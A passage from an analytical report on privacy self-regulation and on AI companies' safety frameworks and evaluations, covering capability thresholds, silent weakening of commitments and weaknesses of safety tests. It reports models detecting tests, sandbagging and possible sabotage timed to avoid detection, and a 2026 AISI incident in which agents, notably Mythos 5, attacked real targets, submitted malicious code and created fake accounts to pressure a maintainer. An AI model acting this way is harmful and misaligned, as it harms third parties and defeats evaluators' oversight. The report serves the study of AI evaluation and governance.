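TRUSTe, which sells privacy seals, had certified 391 of the sites with compact policies. Leon and colleagues found errors at 134 of them, again 34%, so certified sites did no better than the rest. TRUSTe's president, Fran Maier, acknowledged that its reviews did not routinely cover P3P, and blamed the errors on the standard, which she said had become irrelevant.

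That was a reasonable defence, since few browsers supported P3P. But in 2014 the FTC also charged TRUSTe with failing to carry out the annual reviews it had promised of certified companies in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled.

Listokin (2015), in *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security*, tested whether the seal made a difference. Among the 10,000 most visited websites, she matched certified sites with uncertified ones of similar size and industry, and compared how both groups changed from 2007 to 2015. Sites that gained the seal in that period became almost 5% less likely than their matches to have a good trustworthiness score. Certified sites also became more likely to have reported a data breach. The trustworthiness result disappeared when she looked only at sites that had held the seal throughout.

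Listokin admits that her measures were poor. The trustworthiness score depended partly on whether a site had posted a privacy statement, so sites scored higher for the kind of paperwork whose value was in question. A reported breach can reflect bad luck or honest reporting as well as weak security. Different privacy scores for the same sites also barely agreed. The study gives little reason to think TRUSTe's seal improved privacy, but it is weak evidence that the seal made it worse.

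### The assessments of Facebook

FTC orders were meant to be a stronger check. A settlement that became final in 2012 required Facebook to hire an outside assessor every two years. David Vladeck, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, said auditors would make sure that Facebook and Google kept the commitments in their privacy policies.

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018), which obtained a redacted copy of the report. By then Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million users. Facebook's executives had learned of the misuse in December 2015, during the period PwC assessed, and had not told the users affected. CBS News noted that the redacted report left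 it unclear whether the executives had told PwC.

In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, who had worked at the FTC, explains how such a report could find no problems. Google and Facebook had chosen a type of review called an attestation, in which managers write down what their privacy programme does and the assessor looks for evidence that it does those things. One security expert Gray quotes compares this kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Google's list had seven points, such as having a written programme and employees who worked on it.

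The choice of evidence matters as much as the criteria. To check whether a company bans weak passwords, an assessor can read its password policy or try to set up an account with one. Under the accounting standards PwC followed, written policies often counted as evidence, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. A company being assessed could also change the standard from one assessment to the next, as Facebook did.

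A tougher review might still have missed Cambridge Analytica, which misused the data outside Facebook's systems. But an assessor who tested a sample of apps could have found out how little Facebook checked them.

The FTC changed the arrangement in its $5 billion settlement with Facebook. The new order, which a court approved in 2020, requires an FTC-approved assessor to identify gaps in the privacy programme. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), Protti, Facebook's product privacy chief, welcomed the first report and wrote that the agreement had improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach. The new assessor, Protiviti, was more critical and found "gaps and weaknesses", including a need for stronger independent oversight of privacy within the company, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and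 weaknesses*. Facebook and the FTC redacted most of the details.

In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the order, citing the assessor's findings, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*. The FTC proposed new terms, including a ban on making money from minors' data. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the FTC was relying on an outdated report, the first in a series, about a programme that was still new. Even if the objection is right, the redesigned assessment gave the FTC criticism it could act on, which PwC's report had not.

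### EPIC's report on risk assessments

Under newer privacy laws, companies must assess their own risks. California's privacy act requires an assessment when a business sells personal information, uses automated systems for sensitive decisions, or trains such systems on personal information. In *Assessing the Assessments*, a June 2025 report for EPIC, Tobin-Miyaji argues that to make these assessments useful, companies should complete them before they start using a system, employ independent experts, routinely send the results to regulators, and publish them. Tobin-Miyaji calls the rules that California's privacy agency proposed in May 2025 "diluted" and warns that companies will invoke trade secrets to avoid publication.

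This advocacy report describes many harms but does not show that assessments would prevent them. One of its examples does illustrate why assessors should be independent. The health software company Epic, which has no connection with EPIC, claimed that its algorithm could predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 76% to 83% accuracy. An assessor who accepted those figures would have approved the algorithm, but a later study of 27,000 patients found that its accuracy was about 63% and that it had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

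California finalised its rules in September 2025. Companies must send the agency summary information and a signed statement that they did the assessments, but they must hand over the full assessments only if officials ask.

### Shoppers and opt-out tools

People do act on privacy information when they can take it in at a glance. Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and others invited 89 people to try a shopping search engine and buy two items with their own credit cards. Only one of the items was likely to raise privacy concerns. The researchers arranged prices so that the shops with the best privacy policies charged the most. Without privacy ratings, most people bought from the cheapest shops. When the researchers displayed ratings, a significant number paid extra to buy from shops that protected privacy better, especially for the sensitive item. Ratings had the most influence when they appeared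 in the search results, before people had visited any shop.

This is good evidence that customers ignore privacy policies partly because the policies are hard to use. It is more convincing than a survey because the participants spent real money. But it was a small laboratory study, and the search engine it tested took its ratings from websites' P3P policies. A shop that lied in its policy could have earned a good rating and used it to charge more.

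People had trouble opting out of targeted advertising. In 2011, Cranor and her colleagues asked 48 people in Pittsburgh to each set up one of nine tools for limiting it, so only about five people tested each tool. All nine tools had serious usability problems. Most participants wanted to block most or all targeted advertising and believed they had, but many were wrong. Even after a successful opt-out, a company might still be free to track someone as long as it stopped showing them targeted advertisements.

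### Breach laws and identity theft

Breach laws have better evidence behind them. States adopted them in different years, so researchers could compare how identity theft changed in states that had a law and in states that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti did this in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), using identity theft reports to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

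Many victims never report identity theft, and a breach notice may prompt some of them to do so, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. Kesari's later study, which also used reports to the FTC, found that a basic duty to tell customers had little effect, but laws that also made companies notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Customers can do little with a breach notice beyond watching their accounts, whereas a regulator can investigate the company.

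A fall of 6% or 10% is a real benefit, and people get it without reading any policies. But it provides no evidence about tracking, profiling or the sale of data.

### New limits on collecting and using data

Some laws now restrict those practices directly. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR's data minimisation rule prevents a social network from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type of data. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems had brought the case against Meta.

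California's privacy act also limits new uses of data. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a health information website. He alleged that Healthline had violated the act's purpose limitation rule by sharing with advertisers the titles of articles people read, including titles suggesting that a reader had been diagnosed with a particular illness.

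Many state privacy laws let a company collect whatever it needs for the purposes stated in its privacy policy, so it can collect more by rewriting the policy. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act of 2024 instead limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the product or service the customer requested. It also bans the sale of sensitive data, such as health information, even if the customer agrees.

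So in Maryland, the school app from the earlier example could not collect parents' browsing histories just because its policy mentioned advertising. But the law still relies on an opt-out for much targeted advertising to adults, so the company might be able to use the names and pick-up times it already needs for the service for advertising unless parents opt out. The law applies to data processing from April 2026, and until April 2027 the attorney general may give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. It is too early to judge whether companies will collect less data or just describe their services more broadly.

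## Do AI companies' safety frameworks narrow what counts as safety?

Privacy had a written starting point in the HEW principles of 1973, so we can see what later lists left out. AI safety has a looser starting point in the promises that companies and governments made in 2023 and 2024, which covered harms ranging from biological weapons to discrimination. The safety frameworks companies have written since then concentrate on a few of the most extreme harms.

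### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and hacking, and for societal risks such as bias and discrimination. They also promised research on protecting privacy.

That November, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They singled out misuse, loss of human control and cybersecurity as risks of the most advanced models. They also recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and mentioned disinformation.

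At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The promise covered only "severe risks", which each company could largely define for itself. Societal risks remained a subject for research. Governments therefore openly accepted a narrower scope before most companies had written a framework.

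The latest published frameworks include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind and Meta revised theirs in April 2026.

| Document | Weapons, hacking and loss of control | Wider social harms |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; self-replicating models | Bias, discrimination, loss of privacy |
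| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Misuse, including in biotechnology; cyberattacks; loss of control | Harm to human rights, fairness and privacy; disinformation |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "Severe risks", for each company to define | Research only |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | None |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | None |
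| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; misaligned models | Harmful manipulation, added in September 2025 |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | None |

None of the four companies sets a threshold for bias, discrimination or invasions of privacy, so the frameworks cover fewer harms than the early promises did. But the companies had only promised to test for those harms and study them, not to hold back a biased model. The frameworks added a stronger duty about weapons, hacking and loss of control, and left the duty about bias roughly unchanged.

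### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons works like this:

1. OpenAI describes how severe harm could come about. In this case, someone with a basic technical background uses a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon.
2. It defines the ability that would make this more likely. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give such novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021.
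3. Staff test the model during development and before release, looking for signs that it may have reached the threshold.
4. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards the model needs. Top management can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.
5. If the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI may not release it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It must also protect the model against theft.

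OpenAI's framework also sets a "Critical" threshold, which a model would reach if, for example, it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

This rule is substantive because it forbids a release under stated conditions. But the company defines the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The rule also depends on how good the tests are.

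Thresholds have already changed what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It paused some training of advanced models after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

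On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company had to strengthen its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring alone added a computing overhead of about 20%.

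The framework led to a pause and a large computing bill, which a general statement in favour of safety would not have done. However, OpenAI announced in the same month that it was rewriting the framework. A company can change its rules just as they begin to restrict a model.

### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google DeepMind adds it

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, hacking and autonomy. In 2024 the company rated the persuasiveness of text written by its model GPT-4o as a medium risk. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its tracked risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the update as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

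Under the new version, OpenAI tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria, and that it would address the problem through its usage rules and by investigating misuse such as influence operations.

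Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. The term means misusing a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for harmful manipulation, but in March 2026 the company added early-stage risk levels for it to a separate document it keeps for legal compliance.

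Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-written content can influence people as effectively as human-written content, so it is hard to argue that persuasion can't be measured. These results don't establish that AI persuasion will cause a disaster, because people may be harder to sway outside an experiment. But under OpenAI's definition of severity, even much stronger evidence might not bring persuasion within the framework. Suppose a campaign used chatbots to swing a close national election. Nobody would have to die, and economists would struggle to put a price on the result, so the harm could fall outside the framework no matter how persuasive the model was. The FTC's test of substantial injury had a similar effect on privacy.

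Some developers have removed a harm from their safety frameworks while others have added the same one, so one company's deletion is good evidence of narrowing at that company but not across the industry.

### What happens to harms that are hard to measure

The requirement that a risk be measurable also affects dangers central to AI safety. OpenAI has a second list, called "research categories", for abilities that don't meet the five criteria. Some of them need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. The list includes sandbagging (performing differently on a safety test than in real use), undermining safeguards, and surviving or replicating without human help.

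These abilities could matter more than some that OpenAI tracks, since a model that hides what it can do could appear to fall below every other threshold. A company that chooses what to track partly by what tests can detect may leave out the worst cases.

OpenAI still has to act on the abilities on its second list. If it finds sandbagging, it must either work around the problem or assume that the model is as capable as a cautious estimate allows. If a model reaches the High threshold in any tracked category, the company must also report on its safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI therefore has to address the hard-to-measure dangers, but mostly once a model has crossed a threshold that is easier to test.

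Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified. These developers named a few familiar dangers, such as weapons and hacking, but did not define a process for noticing others.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also promise less about the harms in its framework while keeping the list the same. In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced beyond its ability to apply the required safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), an intermediate version, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

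Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation, treats this version as a substantial change. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
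- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

Outside these situations, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one. It explains that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

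That is a serious argument, and one company's pause might achieve little in a close race. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the old promise would have been most useful then. The requirements Anthropic added in February are mainly procedural. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, set public goals for its safety work, and in some circumstances let outside experts review the report. It also commissions a roughly annual check of its own compliance, which "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

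Anthropic has still paused releases since the change. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is good evidence that the company will still give up revenue for safety, but it gives outsiders less to rely on than the old commitment did, because Anthropic no longer promises to do the same next time.

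### Zhu's count of silent revisions

Anthropic announced its retreat from the pause commitment and defended it at length. Companies also make many smaller changes, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often they disclose them. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with every changelog and announcement. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version, and from these Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments.

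For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added it, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn about the change.

 

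xAI published no accounts of its revisions, so the main figures come from the eight pairs that had one. Those pairs contained 392 material changes. On a strict reading, 64% were silent, meaning that the company's account either left the change out or mentioned its general subject without making clear what had changed. On a lenient reading, which counts only changes whose subject the account never mentioned, 30% were silent.

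Google DeepMind used to have a threshold for AI that made progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020 to 2024. It removed the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. A reader would know that the definitions had changed but not that this one had become vaguer, so the change is silent only on the strict reading. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. The second framework left outside testing to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this, so the change is silent on both readings.

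Zhu also found that 75% of traced changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments, which this figure leaves out, also count as changes. Zhu treated changes that made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another as weakenings, and without these mixed cases the 75% becomes 70%. On the strict reading, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, but on the lenient reading the gap almost disappears.

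The study has other limits:

- AI models from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first round of coding and carried out all the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded the texts independently.
- The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict one barely moved.
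- Each change counts once, whether it affects a promise to halt training or the timing of an internal meeting.
- Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

The strict figure also excludes five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the accompanying prose omitted two of them. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, in February 2026.

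Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it became stronger or weaker. California and the EU already require companies to explain their revisions, but a company can give general reasons without identifying each change. The list would let regulators and journalists notice when a framework has been weakened without comparing two long documents line by line, though it would not stop companies from weakening one.

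### Vaguer rules and low scores

Several of these revisions are evidence against the idea that safety is becoming a checklist. Google DeepMind removed a number that outsiders could have checked. xAI had limited how often a model could give dishonest answers on a test called MASK, but replaced that limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. Anthropic stopped specifying lists of safeguards for future models because it found the lists too rigid, and now asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe.

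A strong argument can cover dangers that a list would miss, so the change could make the policy broader. But under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether the argument is strong enough. A safety framework can lose force because outsiders have too little to check, unlike privacy law, which lost force when regulators settled for what they could easily check.

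Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to by scoring twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect impossible standards.

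Stelling and colleagues found that many companies' safety frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may work better for improving a company's own practices than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

These scores rate only the documents, and a careful company could have a vague framework. A company could also raise its score by adding sentences, as the website operators of 1999 planned to do with their privacy policies. Most of the criteria come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, so companies might reasonably dispute them. At least six of the twelve developers have revised their frameworks since the study appeared. Still, vague wording is a defect because it makes a company's promises hard to enforce,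 even if the company behaves well.

Bengio and colleagues are more positive about the spread of frameworks. They count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 and describe this as an expansion of the industry's safety commitments. They note that most such efforts remain voluntary.

### Singhal on security and safety

Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that AI companies' safety frameworks deliver security instead of safety. An international engineering standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and what is tolerable depends on society's values. Security, in Singhal's account, means enforcing a boundary that a system's owner has drawn. AI developers draw the boundary, test whether the model stays inside it, and decide for themselves what risk is acceptable. Singhal also notes that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute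 in 2025 and refocused it on national security and crime.

A developer can keep a model within limits the developer set without anyone asking whether those limits are right. Something similar happened to privacy, where a company can protect its data from intruders while the question of whether it should have the data goes unasked.

Singhal draws the contrast too sharply, though. Thresholds for biological weapons exist to protect the public, and Anthropic's risk reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. That is a safety question in Singhal's own sense, but the weakness is that Anthropic answers it itself.

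### Priorities, usage policies and learning

Companies have a good reason to concentrate on catastrophe. OpenAI says it sets a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Unlike a biased hiring tool, which a company can correct, an engineered virus cannot be recalled. A framework that covered every harm might also make it harder for executives to see which results should stop a release. Bengio and colleagues similarly dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from their 2026 report, partly to avoid duplicating the work of other bodies.

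Companies also address some harms outside their safety frameworks. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on effects on society. These can protect people, but a usage policy mainly restricts customers, so moving a harm there from the framework removes a limit on the company's own decisions, even if the company takes the harm seriously. If a political consultant uses a chatbot to deceive voters, the developer can enforce its usage policy by closing the consultant's account. A persuasion threshold in the framework would require the developer to add safeguards before releasing a model that persuasive to anyone.

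Some revisions to safety frameworks reflect what companies have learned from using them. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment every three months, but lengthened the interval because staff were running frequent tests at the expense of better ones. The longer interval could produce better evidence, even though it looks like a weakening on paper. In July 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research, admitting that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

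The change to Anthropic's pause commitment is harder to defend as a response to new knowledge about risk, because the company's main argument concerned its competitors. OpenAI likewise allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against one another's could lower their standards together. A developer that relaxes a rule because of new test results can publish them for others to examine, but a rival's actions only provide information about the market and don't make the developer's own model less dangerous.

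## Do AI safety evaluations measure safety or what is easy to test?

A capability threshold holds back a dangerous model only if a test shows that the model has crossed it. The test therefore needs construct validity, meaning that it measures what its makers say it measures. A bathroom scale, for example, has high construct validity for weight but low validity for health. Similarly, a safety evaluation can give precise, repeatable scores for something other than safety.

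### How a worry about weapons becomes a score

Many people worry that AI could help someone kill on a large scale with a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, describes one way to test for this. Evaluators ask novices to carry out a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Getting from the worry to that number takes five decisions:

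1. The evaluators choose a scenario. If they choose novices making a known weapon, the result reveals little about experts designing a new one.
2. They choose a task. Volunteers can't make a real weapon, so they do something harmless that resembles it. If the substitute leaves out the hardest step, the model will look more dangerous than it is.
3. They set the conditions. Volunteers might get a few days with the model, while a determined attacker could spend months learning to get the best out of it. This makes the model look safer than it is.
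4. They calculate a score. Suppose 10 of 100 volunteers succeed without the model and 15 of 100 succeed with it. The evaluators could call this an increase of five percentage points or of 50%, and with so few volunteers it could easily be chance.
5. The developer interprets the score. Someone has to decide whether the increase is large enough to count as crossing the threshold.

A multiple-choice quiz on microbiology would be much cheaper, and evaluators could repeat it for every new model. But it would measure what the model knows, not whether a novice could use that knowledge.

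Quizzes also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, once a standard test of general knowledge. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't been trained on the answers can't score much above 93%. Once all the leading models score close to that limit, the test is no longer useful for comparing them.

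### Safety benchmarks that tracked general ability

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues investigated whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything besides general ability. For dozens of chat models, they compared safety scores with general capabilities and with the computation used in training. If more capable models reliably score better on a safety benchmark, the benchmark is probably measuring capability.

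On many of the benchmarks, a developer could train a larger model, see its "safety" score rise, and present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. The paper calls this safetywashing. For example, on an honesty test that asks about common misconceptions, a larger model would score better because it knows more facts, even if it is just as willing to deceive its users.

A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more about drug interactions may give safer medical advice, although its score doesn't measure how much work the developer did on safety. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. Random scores would not correlate with capability either.

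Their study dates from when most safety benchmarks scored a chatbot's answers. Evaluators now also test agents, which can use software and take actions, and these tests give further reason not to treat capability as a sign of safety. Mythos 5 was one of Anthropic's most capable models in 2026, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both found it the most aggressive model they tested after an incident that July.

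### What 1,000 clean trials can rule out

Even a test of the right behaviour can miss rare failures. Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 chances to do something harmful, and it never does. If the trials are independent and the model fails with probability *p* in each, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>.

Statisticians then find the highest *p* that would still give a clean record at least a 5% chance, the usual cut-off. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.003, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, ten million uses of the model would produce about 30,000 failures.

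If a model passes every trial, its true failure rate could be zero, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Evaluators would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out more than 100 failures in ten million uses.

The trials must also be independent. Evaluators might write ten scenarios and run each one 100 times. If the model always does the same thing in the same scenario, they have only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 26%. Even a million independent trials are weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use if users do things that the scenarios leave out.

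### Models that recognise tests

Models can also undermine a test by detecting that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails those, but fails 1% of the time otherwise. In 1,000 trials, it can fail only in the roughly 100 that it doesn't recognise, so its chance of a clean record is about 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. It would still fail about 100,000 times in ten million uses, more than three times the upper bound that the evaluators calculated.

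This possibility makes good results hard to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, though two frequently refused tasks. But AISI acknowledged in November 2025 that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this. It also planned further work on measuring whether models detect that they are being tested. Evaluators would expect to see no sabotage from either a trustworthy model or a cautious untrustworthy one.

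But a model that thinks it is in a test doesn't always behave better. If it believes the people and computers around it are simulated, it may do things that would be harmful if they were real.

### AISI's July incident and the October replay

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could hack. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to find out what they were capable of. In one challenge, an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Some of the agents went beyond that network and targeted real people and organisations.

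AISI found 19 such cases in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm.

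One explanation is that the model thought its targets were part of the simulation. AISI's researchers examined this by replaying the scenario in a simulated copy of the original test, and published their results in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model did often reason that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate (AISI, 2026). Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

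A mistaken belief is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the replay was still a simulation, and a model might doubt a statement that the target is real even if it gives the expected answer when asked about harm.

The replay also shows why evaluators can't rely on a model's answers to questions about right and wrong. If they had only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would be harmful, they would often have got a reassuring answer. The FTC had a similar problem when it scored websites' privacy statements without checking their practices.

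Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater test awareness explains the improvement. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but it may not if the models behaved better only because they detected a test.

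Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by keeping the task the same and gradually removing the signs that it is a test. If the newer models attack more as the signs disappear, test awareness explains at least part of the improvement. If they keep behaving well, training is the more likely explanation.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss every failure as an effect of the test while taking credit for every success.

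### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Another weakness of tests for particular dangers is that someone has to think of the danger first. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more general measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code, and the training process rewards good results. Perplexity measures only what the model learned in pretraining, and works like this:

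1. The model reads a text that was not in its training data. The text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The evaluators take the probabilities that it gave to the correct tokens and calculate their geometric mean. Perplexity is one divided by that mean.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one-quarter would have a perplexity of 4. If that probability rose to one-half, the perplexity would fall to 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

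Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects models to gain more "transformative capabilities" soon but doesn't know what they will be, and he warned that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects models to get better at recognising tests. A general measure could therefore give warning of dangers that nobody has written a test for.

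He proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one did not.

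Perplexity measures capability, so a low limit could make AI safer only by slowing it down. Only the proposal's milestone for raising the limit concerns safety directly, and it is much harder to express as a number.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's article and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets them out.

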